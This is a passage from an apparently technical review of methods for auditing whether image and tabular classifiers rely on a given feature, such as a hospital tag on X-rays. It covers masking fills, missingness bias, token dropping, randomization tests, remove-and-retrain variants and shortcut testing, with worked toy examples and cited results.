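| Draw from the tag's overall distribution | whether the output depends on a tag that has no connection with the rest of the input | 50% |
| Draw given the core signal $c$ alone | whether the output depends on what $c$ can't predict about the tag | 29.5% |
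| Draw given the border and font | whether the output depends on what the copies can't predict about the tag | 0% |
| Generative inpainting | depends on what the generator paints | 0% if it restores the tag, 50% if it paints plain background |
| Dropping the region's tokens | whether the output changes when the model receives nothing from the region | 50% |

Any fill unrelated to the original tag gives 50%, because model T's new answer then matches its old one by chance on half the images.

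### Constants, blur and noise

The simplest fill is a constant, such as black pixels, the average color of the dataset, or a placeholder word. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that there is no clear justification for treating any of these as neutral. A model may respond to a black rectangle the same way it responds to hospital A's tag. Covering the tag would then leave the model's output on hospital A's images unchanged, even if the model treats hospital B's tag very differently.

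Blurring makes the filled region look more natural but can leave the feature in place. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what many of the images showed. If hospital A prints white tags and hospital B gray ones, a blurred tag still identifies the hospital, and a model that relies on it will pass the test. Noise destroys the content more thoroughly, but it adds a texture that real X-rays don't have.

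### Draws from the data

Drawing a replacement from the overall distribution gives a real value, such as the tag of another randomly chosen X-ray. With two equally common tags, half the draws match the original tag, so model T flips on only 50% of inputs. With ten equally common hospitals, 90% of draws would change the tag.

Such draws can create combinations that never occur, like hospital A's tag inside hospital B's border. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) argue in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that replacements should stay within what the real data could contain. A model has learned only from such data, so its behavior elsewhere can be misleading. The usual way to do this is a conditional draw, which picks a value that is plausible given the rest of the input.

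A conditional draw changes the feature less often, and so hides some of the model's use of it. In the toy world, the tag agrees with the core signal $c$ on 82% of inputs. If the tester draws a new tag given $c$ alone, the new tag also agrees with $c$ 82% of the time. Old and new tags differ when exactly one of them agrees with $c$, which happens with probability

$$2\times 0.82\times 0.18=0.295 .$$

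Model T therefore flips on 29.5% of inputs. If the tag agreed with $c$ 99% of the time, it would flip on only 2%.

If the draw also depends on the border and font, the flip rate falls to zero. The border and font each determine the tag, so the draw always returns the original tag and leaves the input unchanged. A model that uses nothing but the tag therefore passes the test with the most realistic fill in the table.

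The tester can detect this problem by recording how often the fill changed the feature. For model T, the fill given $c$ changed 29.5% of tags, and every change flipped the prediction. The fill given the copies changed no tags, so its zero flip rate provides no evidence about the model. Running model T as a positive control would also reveal the problem.

A better remedy is to remove the tag, border and font together and redraw all three based on the rest of the input. Model T and model M, which takes the majority of the three, then each change their prediction on 29.5% of inputs.

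### Generative inpainting

For images, nobody can write down the distribution of a region given its surroundings, so testers use a generative model to fill the region in. Burns and colleagues did this with a photograph of two impalas. The classifier, Inception v3, gave the correct class a probability of 0.904. Painting over the left impala lowered this to 0.898, and painting over the right one lowered it to 0.307. They conclude that the model doesn't use the left impala. However, the right impala was still in the picture when they removed the left one. The 0.307 that remained without the right impala might come partly from the left one, and removing both would test this.

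A bad inpainting can make an irrelevant region look important. In a photograph of an airship, replacing a patch of sky with an unrealistic fill lowered the probability from 0.970 to 0.811, and the method marked the sky as important. Replacing the airship itself lowered it to 0.052. Small changes to the region also affect the results. When Burns and colleagues shifted their boxes diagonally by one pixel, on average 75% of the boxes selected in either of two runs were selected in both.

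A good inpainting has the opposite risk. A generator trained on X-rays from the same two hospitals might learn that a certain border goes with a certain tag, and paint the original tag back in. A generator trained on other images would be more likely to paint plain background, but the audited model may never have seen an X-ray without a tag. The tester has to look at the filled images to know which happened.

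### When the fill itself changes the prediction

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by whatever replaces the removed pixels. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. When they blacked out the patches, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted toward unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least prominent regions first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most new predictions had little to do with the original ones. Filling the patches with average or random colors gave similar results.

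A black rectangle over the hospital tag could therefore change a diagnosis even if the model ignores the tag. It could also hide the model's use of the tag. Suppose hospital B's tag raises the model's score for pneumonia by 1 point, and a black rectangle also raises it by 1 point. Covering the tag on images from hospital B then leaves the score unchanged.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the problem in medical models. In their main example, a model correctly finds a brain tumor in a scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model predicts "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. Across the dataset, predictions shift toward "healthy" even when the researchers avoid covering the central patches, where tumors are most likely to be.

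They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_k p'_k\log\frac{p'_k}{p_k} .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $p'_k$ is the share after removal. The measure is zero if the shares are the same. If the model assigns half of the complete inputs to each of two classes, then assigns 78% to one of them after removal, the measure is about 0.17.

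This measure compares only the total number of predictions in each class, so it can miss a bias. If removal turns 100 predictions of "tumor" into "healthy" and 100 of "healthy" into "tumor", the result is zero. The measure can also indicate a bias where there is none. If 60% of patients are healthy and the tester removes all the useful evidence, even an ideal model would predict "healthy" for everyone, so the class shares would change a great deal.

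Their correction leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output scores.

1. Collect pairs of complete inputs and the same inputs with parts removed.
2. Run the model on both and record its scores $z$ on the incomplete input and its predicted class on the complete one.
3. Fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that the corrected scores $Wz+b$ on the incomplete input predict the class that the model chose on the complete one.
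4. Repeat this for each share of the input removed, since the bias grows with the size of the removal.

The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. On one of three imaging datasets, the measure was 0.170 without correction, 0.097 with the average color instead of black, and 0.0088 with the correction. With two equally common classes, 0.0088 would mean that the model assigns about 57% of inputs to one of them.

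Sridhar and colleagues designed the correction to improve explanations. In an audit of non-use it can backfire, because it learns to restore the original predictions. Suppose a model predicts 1 when the score

$$s=2(2t-1)+(2c-1)$$

is positive. The tag counts double, so the prediction always equals the tag, and a swap flips every prediction. Suppose also that the model treats a black patch like a tag of 0. With the tag covered, the score is −1 or −3, the model always predicts 0, and half the predictions flip. A correction fitted on these covered images would move the cutoff to between −3 and −1, so that the corrected model predicts $c$. Since $c$ agrees with the tag 82% of the time, the flip rate falls from 50% to 18%, although the model uses the tag exactly as before. An auditor who wants to apply the correction should fit it on images with other regions covered, away from the tag and its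 copies.

A simpler control is to cover an area of the same size elsewhere in each image and compare the two flip rates. If covering the tag flips 6% of predictions and covering random areas also flips 6%, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the tag. It doesn't show that the model ignores the tag either, because the two covers may flip predictions on different images for different reasons.

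A dishonest developer can also exploit missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues note that someone can design a model that hides its use of race or gender from methods that test it on unnatural inputs. For example, a model could output the tag when a real one is present and switch to the core signal when there is a black rectangle. Covering the tag would then flip 18% of predictions, while swapping it would flip 100%. If the model switched to the border instead, covering the tag would flip none.

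### Dropping tokens

Some models can process an input with a part missing. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can delete the ones that cover the tag before they reach those layers. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and nothing replaces the deleted ones.

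Dropping patches instead of filling them in leaves no black rectangle that the model could misclassify as a crossword. Jain and colleagues tested this on the same photographs with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. When they dropped patches at random, its predictions stayed spread over the classes, and many stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

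Comparing ViT-S with ResNet-50 changes both the type of network and the method of removal. A better comparison is between dropping tokens and blacking out pixels in the same vision transformer. Jain and colleagues found that black patches biased ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the type of network. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. They also found that training with half the patches missing hardly changed how ViT-S responded to removal, but changed ResNet-50's response a lot. This suggests that a vision transformer trained on complete images already copes with missing tokens.

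One of their experiments is close to a real audit. They took 21,634 photographs with people in them, removed the people, and checked whether the models still recognized the other objects. The vision transformer's list of objects changed less than the ResNet's. This could be because dropping tokens causes less bias, or because the transformer relies less on people to recognize things like sports equipment. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since nobody knows how much either model relies on people.

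Results on medical data are less encouraging. Sridhar and colleagues modified a vision transformer to ignore the removed patches, following Jain and colleagues, but the bias measure on the imaging dataset above fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. They also tried XGBoost, a decision-tree method for tabular data with built-in handling of missing values. Using that built-in handling raised the measure from 0.102 to 0.213 on one of the tabular datasets. A model that accepts missing input doesn't necessarily handle it well, so a tester should still run the control with randomly chosen regions.

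Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, built an audit on token dropping. They drop one token at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k},$$

where $\hat y$ is the probability with all tokens and $\hat y_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$. This takes 196 extra runs per image. They then divide the largest fall outside the box around the labeled object by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 indicates that the model relies more on something outside the object. Among the images with high ratios, they found some in which the most influential tokens covered a watermark.

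Kang and colleagues give weak evidence that their method avoids missingness bias. It consists of eight images that vision transformers classified correctly with tokens dropped but ResNet-50 misclassified with patches masked, so the comparison again changes both the model and the removal method. They acknowledge that they haven't validated their scores against known cases of reliance.

Dropping a single token can also miss a feature that the model uses, because neighboring patches often contain similar information. In the model trained with ordinary labels, removing the most influential token changed the probability of the correct class by only 6 percentage points on average. The tester therefore has to drop every token that the tag or any of its copies touches.

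Even complete removal can miss a dependence that a swap would find. Suppose a model outputs the tag if there is one and the border if there isn't. The border agrees with the tag on every natural image, so removing the tag never changes the model's answer, but swapping it for a different tag always does.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the feature. If hospital A prints long tags and hospital B prints short ones, a hole that fits the tag exactly still identifies the hospital. Dropping tokens has the same problem, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. The tester can avoid this by removing the same area from every image.

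Tokens are fairly coarse units, so removing a tag that crosses the edge of a patch also removes part of the surrounding image. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) describes a method for convolutional networks that can mask individual pixels. It passes the mask through the network and pads the masked area again at every layer, so that the model relies mainly on the unmasked pixels. With up to half the image removed in random patches, a ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet images correctly. The method can also remove an object without revealing it through the shape of the mask.

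### Models that respond to a feature's absence

Deleting a feature only tests inputs that contain it, so it can miss a model's reliance on the feature's absence. Suppose that only harmless moles in the training data have colored patches beside them, and a classifier predicts "malignant" only when a mole looks suspicious and has no patch. Deleting the patch from a picture of a harmless mole doesn't change the prediction, because the mole still doesn't look suspicious. But adding a patch to a picture of a suspicious mole changes the prediction to "benign".

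In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit in a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this with a negative connection from a second unit that detects the concept, plus a positive input from something else that activates the first unit when the concept is missing.

They looked for such units in three ImageNet models. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random, to control for the effect of pasting in anything at all, or chosen because it activated the unit least. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. In ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were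 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. In several cases, features of one dog breed suppressed a unit that responded to a similar breed.

In their experiment on skin images, they added a colored patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, then trained models with and without penalties on the patch's attribution. The usual penalty, like the one Ross and colleagues introduced, applies to the patch's attribution for the correct class on images that contain the patch. They also tried extending this penalty to the patch's attribution for the "malignant" output on benign images. The table shows accuracy on the same kinds of lesion with and without the patch.

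| Training | Benign, patch present | Benign, patch deleted | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Usual penalty | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Extended penalty | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

With the usual penalty, deleting the patch from benign images lowered accuracy by 30 points, while inserting it into malignant images lowered it by 71. A tester who only deleted patches would have badly underestimated the model's use of them. The attribution scores would have been even more misleading, because the share of attribution inside the patch on these benign images fell from 0.40 without a penalty to 0.08 with it.

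The extended penalty reduced the model's reliance on the patch but didn't come close to eliminating it. Inserting a patch still lowered the model's accuracy on malignant images from 0.88 to 0.43, so at least 45% of its predictions on them changed. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalty removes the bias because average accuracy on images without patches was 0.81, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data, but accuracy on those images doesn't measure how the model responds to a patch.

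### Randomization tests

When many features are tested, some will seem important by chance. Burns and colleagues propose two tests that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are actually unimportant. Both tests compare the model's output on the original input with its output on inputs where random draws replace one feature.

The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) works as follows.

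1. Compute a statistic $s$ from the model's output on the original input, such as the score of the predicted class.
2. Replace the feature by a draw from a chosen distribution given the other features, and compute the statistic again. Do this $K$ times.
3. Calculate the p-value

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of draws whose statistic is at least } s}{K+1} .$$

4. Repeat this for all $N$ features, and pick a cutoff that keeps the false discovery rate below a target $\alpha$. The usual procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/N$, and selects the first $k$ features.

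This takes $K$ model runs and $K$ draws per feature, which is too expensive when every draw requires a generative model. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) uses a single draw for each feature and records the difference $z_i$ between the original statistic and the new one. If a feature is unimportant in the test's sense, $z_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of large negative differences therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The test selects all features with $z_i\ge z^*$, where $z^*$ is a cutoff that satisfies

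$$\frac{1+\text{number of } z_i\le -z^*}{\text{number of } z_i\ge z^*}\le\alpha .$$

The proof that the OSFT controls the false discovery rate requires the differences to be independent. When each image has up to $N$ features, Burns and colleagues prove only a looser bound of $N\alpha$. They tested 222 hand-picked regions in 50 photographs with $\alpha=0.2$, so at least one photograph had five or more regions. The bound is therefore at least 100% and guarantees nothing. The practical support for the test comes from simulations, where the false discovery rate stayed below the 20% target in nearly every setting and never exceeded 21.2%.

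The simulations also show how often the tests miss important features. One model was a neural network, and the other added a fixed amount to its output for each pair of features that were both at least 3 in absolute value. The table gives the share of important features that each test found when looking for an increase in the output.

| Model and inputs | IRT | OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, independent features | 98% | 96% |
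| Neural network, correlated features | 72% | 61% |
| Threshold model, independent features | 39% | 84% |
| Threshold model, correlated features | 0% | 2.5% |

The failure in the last row probably comes from the conditional draws. When features are strongly correlated, the replacement for a large value is often large too, so it passes the same threshold and the output stays the same.

The number of draws also limits the IRT. With $K=100$, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With 100 features and a target of 20%, the procedure can't select a feature at this p-value unless at least five features reach it. If a model uses only three of the 100, the test will usually select none of them, however strongly the model relies on them.

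A deeper problem, which more draws wouldn't solve, is that these tests detect only surprising effects. Suppose the tester applies the IRT to model T on an X-ray with $t=1$ and draws replacement tags from the overall distribution. The original output is 1, and so are about half of the outputs after replacement, so the p-value is about 0.5. On an X-ray with $t=0$, the p-value is 1. The test never selects the tag, although model T uses nothing else, because an output of 1 isn't unusual when half of all tags produce it.

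The OSFT fails in the same way at any sample size. On 300 X-rays, about 75 replacements lower the output and about 75 raise it, so the ratio is close to 1, far above any sensible target. Burns and colleagues also describe a two-sided version, but it doesn't help here because the original tag is a typical draw from the distribution that supplies the replacements.

Under Burns and colleagues' definition of importance, a test can correctly leave a feature unselected even though the network uses it. In their neural network simulation, each feature has a 30% chance of coming from an unusual distribution and otherwise comes from the same distribution as the replacements. They state that the network always uses every feature, yet a perfect test would leave about 70% of the features unselected because their values are ordinary.

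The same applies to their experiment on film reviews, where the OSFT selected about 4% of 95,518 words. A language model supplied the replacements by predicting each word from its context. If it predicted a synonym, the output would hardly change even if the classifier used the original word, as with Ravuru and Srivastava's sentiment edits. The classifier may therefore still use many of the other 96% of words.

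A tester can use the same draws to count how often changing the feature changes the prediction, instead of checking whether the original output is unusual. With draws from the overall distribution, every change to the feature changes model T's prediction.

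## Removing the feature and training again

If a trained model's accuracy falls when a tester covers the tag, the cause could be the missing tag or the unfamiliar fill. A retraining test addresses this by training a new model on data in which the tag is also covered, so that the fill is familiar to the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). To test which attribution methods find the pixels that matter, ROAR removes the ones each method ranks highest.

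1. Train a network and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average value of each color channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the edited training images, and measure its accuracy on the edited test images. Do this five times and take the average.
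4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other shares, from 10% to 90%.
5. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen pixels.

A good attribution method should lower the new networks' accuracy faster than random choice does.

To test one chosen feature, an auditor can train several models with the feature and several with it removed from all the data, then check whether the difference in average accuracy lies within the margin. This test doesn't require the scores.

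### What retraining changed on ImageNet

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete images fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the edited images. New networks trained on the edited images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information the task required, and the original network's accuracy fell mostly because the edited images were unlike any it had seen.

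They also ran a small experiment in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. The original model's accuracy soon fell, which made the useless inputs look important. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all the useless inputs, 75% of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

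On all three image datasets, removing the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient).

### The retrained model is a different model

Retraining makes the fill values familiar to the model, but it also produces a different model from the one being audited. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters less for their purpose than for an audit.

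Suppose an auditor of model T removes the tag, border and font from the data and trains a new model. The new model learns to output the core signal $c$, which is right 90% of the time, the same accuracy as model T. Accuracy therefore does not drop, even though model T uses only the tag.

Models I, R and M would get the same result, so the retraining test can't distinguish the four models. When the auditor chooses the feature in advance, the original model affects the comparison only through its accuracy, which is 90% for all four. In ROAR, by contrast, the original model also affects which pixels the tester removes.

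Hooker and colleagues discuss a related problem with learning methods that select features. Suppose a linear model is trained with a penalty that sets unneeded coefficients to zero, and it keeps the tag but drops the border. If the auditor deletes the tag and retrains, the new model can use the border instead and lose no accuracy. They recommend masking the inputs that the original model ignores before retraining, so that the new model can't use them. This would work for model T, because removing the tag with everything else masked would lower accuracy from 90% to 50%. But the auditor would already need to know which inputs the model ignores, which is what the audit is meant to find out.

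### What a drop establishes

Hooker and colleagues write that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. That is a reasonable guess when the inputs were chosen using the original model's own scores, but less safe when the auditor chose them.

Suppose the toy world has a second core signal $d$, which also matches the label 90% of the time, independently of $c$ and $t$ given the label. A model that takes the majority of $c$, $d$ and $t$ is 97.2% accurate. Without the tag and its copies, no model can do better than 90%, so retraining without them lowers accuracy by 7.2 points. Yet model I, which outputs $c$ alone, still ignores the tag. The drop shows that the tag is useful and that newly trained models tend to use it, but a model trained earlier may still ignore it.

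A drop does prove use if the audited model is itself more accurate than any model could be without the feature. Let $p$ be the audited model's accuracy and $q$ the best accuracy that any model can reach without the feature and its copies. Now replace the feature and its copies with values drawn at random, regardless of the rest of the input. The model no longer gets any information from them, so it can be right at most $q$ of the time. Its predictions must therefore have changed on a share of inputs

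$$\varphi\ge p-q .$$

For the majority model, the bound is 7.2%. The true share is 9%, because $c$ and $d$ disagree on 18% of inputs and a random tag differs from the original half the time.

Nobody knows $q$ for real data. The retrained model's accuracy is only a lower limit on $q$, since a better model might exist. A bad training run can lower accuracy even if the feature adds nothing, so the auditor should tune the training settings for the edited data as carefully as the developers tuned the original settings.

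| Result | The data | The learning procedure | The audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models do equally well with and without the feature | the rest of the input contains enough information to reach this accuracy | it can do without the feature | it may use the feature on any share of inputs |
| New models do worse without the feature | the feature probably adds information | it probably uses the feature when it can | it may still ignore the feature |
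| The audited model beats every possible model without the feature | the feature adds information | it has used the feature at least once | it uses the feature |

### Null results that come from the accuracy measure

A feature can also be useful on some inputs but have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose that in the toy world $c$ becomes pure noise when $k=1$, so the tag is the only useful signal there. Removing the tag and its copies lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% on these inputs. But they make up only 2% of the data, so overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points and the model passes a test with a margin of 1 point. The auditor can detect the drop by comparing accuracy within each context.

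Class imbalance has a similar effect. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method for tables, applies ROAR by replacing the highest-ranked columns with their training averages and retraining. On one of its datasets, which covers 30,000 credit card clients, the original model was 77.4% accurate. About 78% of those clients did not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone does just as well. Removing columns can hardly lower that accuracy, however much the original model uses them. A measure based on how the model ranks clients would be more sensitive.

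The format of a table can create copies of a feature. The other dataset in *AGOP-IxG*, on income, has 104 columns because each category of a field, such as an occupation, gets its own column. If a two-valued field becomes two columns, each is the exact opposite of the other, so a model retrained without one of them loses no information. The auditor has to remove all the columns that came from the field.

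### Leakage through the shape of the mask

A retrained model can also learn from the gap left by the removed feature. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a model that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the tester removes it, but the retrained model can still infer the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the method a bad score even though it found the right pixels.

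They describe the problem with mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. If $x'$ is the edited image, $y$ the label and $m$ the mask (the map of removed pixels), then

$$I(x';y)=I(x';y\mid m)+I(y;m)-I(y;m\mid x') .$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the edited image. With a constant fill, the mask is almost always visible.

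Rong and colleagues tested how large the leak can be by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

In an audit of a hospital tag, this kind of leak produces a false null result. The auditor can again avoid this by removing the same area from every image.

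Attribution masks differ from image to image, so Rong and colleagues instead changed how removed pixels are filled in. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbors and 1/12 for diagonal ones. When neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The filled pixels blend in with the rest of the image, which makes the mask much harder to detect.

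Rong and colleagues tested ROAD's fill by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and checking whether both gave the same ranking of eight attribution methods. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01. With the new fill it was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other. They concluded that retraining was no longer necessary, so ROAD runs the original model on the filled images. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

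ROAD has become popular because it takes less computation than retraining. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together, chose it over ROAR for this reason. But the evidence for skipping retraining concerns how tests rank attribution methods, and two tests can produce similar rankings with very different accuracies. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, also reports that scores like ROAD's vary widely between models, datasets and stages of training. ROAD has the advantage of letting an auditor test the original model, but it still removes features at test time, though with a better fill, so it has the same problems as other tests of that kind.

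### The objection from the data processing inequality

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, object that a method can improve its ROAR score while losing information about the model. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let $A$ be an attribution map, $\tilde A$ the same map after blurring, $X$ the input, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. Then

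$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

so the blurred map can't reveal more about the model than the original map did.

Their counterexample has two random bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label equal to $X_1$. The attribution map marks the first bit in half the cases and the second in the other half, depending on $Z$. After the tester removes the marked bit, a retrained model can be right 75% of the time, because $X_1$ survives in half the cases. Processing the map so that it always marks the first bit removes all its information about $Z$, but retrained accuracy falls to 50%, which ROAR counts as an improvement.

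Song and colleagues found the same effect on real images. On three datasets, they applied two kinds of blur to the maps from several attribution methods and two baselines, and made 81 comparisons for each kind. One kind lowered the retrained accuracy in 74 comparisons and the other in 76. For ROAD, the counts were 76 and 78. The comparisons aren't independent and some of the differences were small, but the direction is very consistent.

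This seems to be because blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches. When Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% if they removed scattered random pixels and 28% if they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about a model. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbors that show nearly the same thing, while removing a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

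This affects audits because a tag, a face or a background is usually a solid region. The control regions that the auditor removes also have to be solid, because almost any region would look important compared with scattered pixels.

### Later variants

DiffROAR, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, developed, trains one set of models on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked ones:

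$$\text{DiffROAR}=\text{accuracy(top pixels)}-\text{accuracy(bottom pixels)} .$$

A negative value means that the pixels with the lowest scores were more useful. Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinarily trained image models can fail this test badly, while those of models trained to resist small adversarial changes mostly pass. They point out that nobody knows which features a model trained on real data has learned, so they built images with a digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. The gradients of ordinary models often highlighted the meaningless half.

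DiffROAR still measures what the pixels can predict. Suppose the input contains only $c$ and the tag $t$, and an attribution method correctly ranks the tag first for model T. A new model trained on the tag alone and another trained on $c$ alone are each right 90% of the time, so the difference is zero even though the ranking is correct.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, criticize pixel removal for being all or nothing. In their synthetic test, all 64 inputs differ between two classes, and a single remaining input identifies the class about 97% of the time. Accuracy barely falls until almost every input is gone, so ROAR gave good and bad attributions the same score. GOAR instead shifts the whole image against the direction of the attribution, uses a diffusion model to make the result realistic again, and retrains. On a credit dataset with known feature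 importances, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with one measure of attribution quality, compared with −0.63 for ROAR's. This is good evidence that GOAR can rank attribution methods, but the method is of little direct use to an auditor with one specific feature to remove, who has no attribution direction to shift along.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent assessment. It distinguishes what a model has learned from what the data contain. The original model may never have learned to use some informative features, but a retrained model can learn to use them. This difference lets model T pass.

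ROAR's treatment of negative scores partly explains why attribution methods do so badly on it. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores and keeps those with large negative scores. These are evidence for another class, but they can still help a new model identify the correct one. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of features by the size of the score, regardless of sign, retrained accuracy in their example was 6% lower than with random removal. Hooker and colleagues had found a weaker effect of this kind, with squared scores making the basic methods slightly better than random.

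Cai and colleagues suggest a variant, KAFT-C, that stays closer to the original model by keeping the highest-ranked features, freezing the network's hidden layers and retraining only the final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this takes about 1% of the computation of full retraining. An auditor could adapt the idea by removing the tag and its copies and retraining only the final layer. If model T's hidden layers represent only the tag, accuracy would fall to 50% and the test would reveal the dependence. But if they also represent $c$, which the original final layer ignored, the new final layer can use it and keep accuracy at 90%. The test then shows what the hidden layers contain, which may be more than the model uses.

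*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that retraining methods don't directly assess the explanation of a particular prediction made by the original model.

### Shortcut testing

A tester can vary how much information a model holds about a feature instead of removing the feature completely. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this with patients' ages in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Their method, ShorT, tests whether a model's use of age makes it less fair without making it much more accurate.

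1. Take a network that detects a condition in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs (effusion), and add a second output that predicts the patient's age.
2. During training, multiply the age output's effect on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes these layers represent age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age information out.
3. Train five models for each of 25 factors, which makes 125 models.
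4. Freeze the shared layers of each model and train a simple linear predictor of age on top. The larger its average error, the less age information the model holds.
5. Measure how much the rates of true and false positives change with age. This is the measure of unfairness.
6. Compute the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness across the models.

A negative correlation means models with less age information tend to be fairer. Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. In the biased version, patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without it. In the balanced version, the two groups' ages roughly matched.

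| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlation is strongest where age is the most useful shortcut, as we would expect if the method works. The test also detected a link between race information and unfairness in a model for diagnosing enlarged hearts.

The experiment is good evidence that holding information isn't the same as using it. Among models that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

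Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of shortcut learning for acne, a condition closely linked to age, where the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075). This null result is weaker than the one for the balanced X-ray data. The reported figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.36 to 0.02 for acne, which includes the correlation that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The interval for the balanced X-ray data is about −0.07 to 0.29, which excludes that correlation.

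ShorT tests a family of models. As Brown and colleagues say, it shows whether shortcut learning is statistically present in a training setup, but not how strong it is. Only the five models with a factor of zero had the same training as an ordinary model, and a correlation across all 125 can't establish how any one of them reaches its answers. Because the correlation is with unfairness, it can also miss uses of age that leave error rates unchanged. For example, if a model used age to correct some diagnoses but got equally many others wrong within each age group, its error rates by age would be the same as those of a model that ignores age.

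### Deploying a model that never receives the field

Developers can also use retraining to replace a model when they doubt that it ignores a feature. If the deployed system never gives the new model that field, the model's output can't change when only that field changes. This guarantees the strongest meaning of "ignores", constant everywhere, and the guarantee doesn't depend on a sample or a margin. A null result in the retraining test means that developers can switch to the new model without losing accuracy.

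Always giving the old model the same tag would provide the same guarantee without retraining, but model T's accuracy would fall to 50%.

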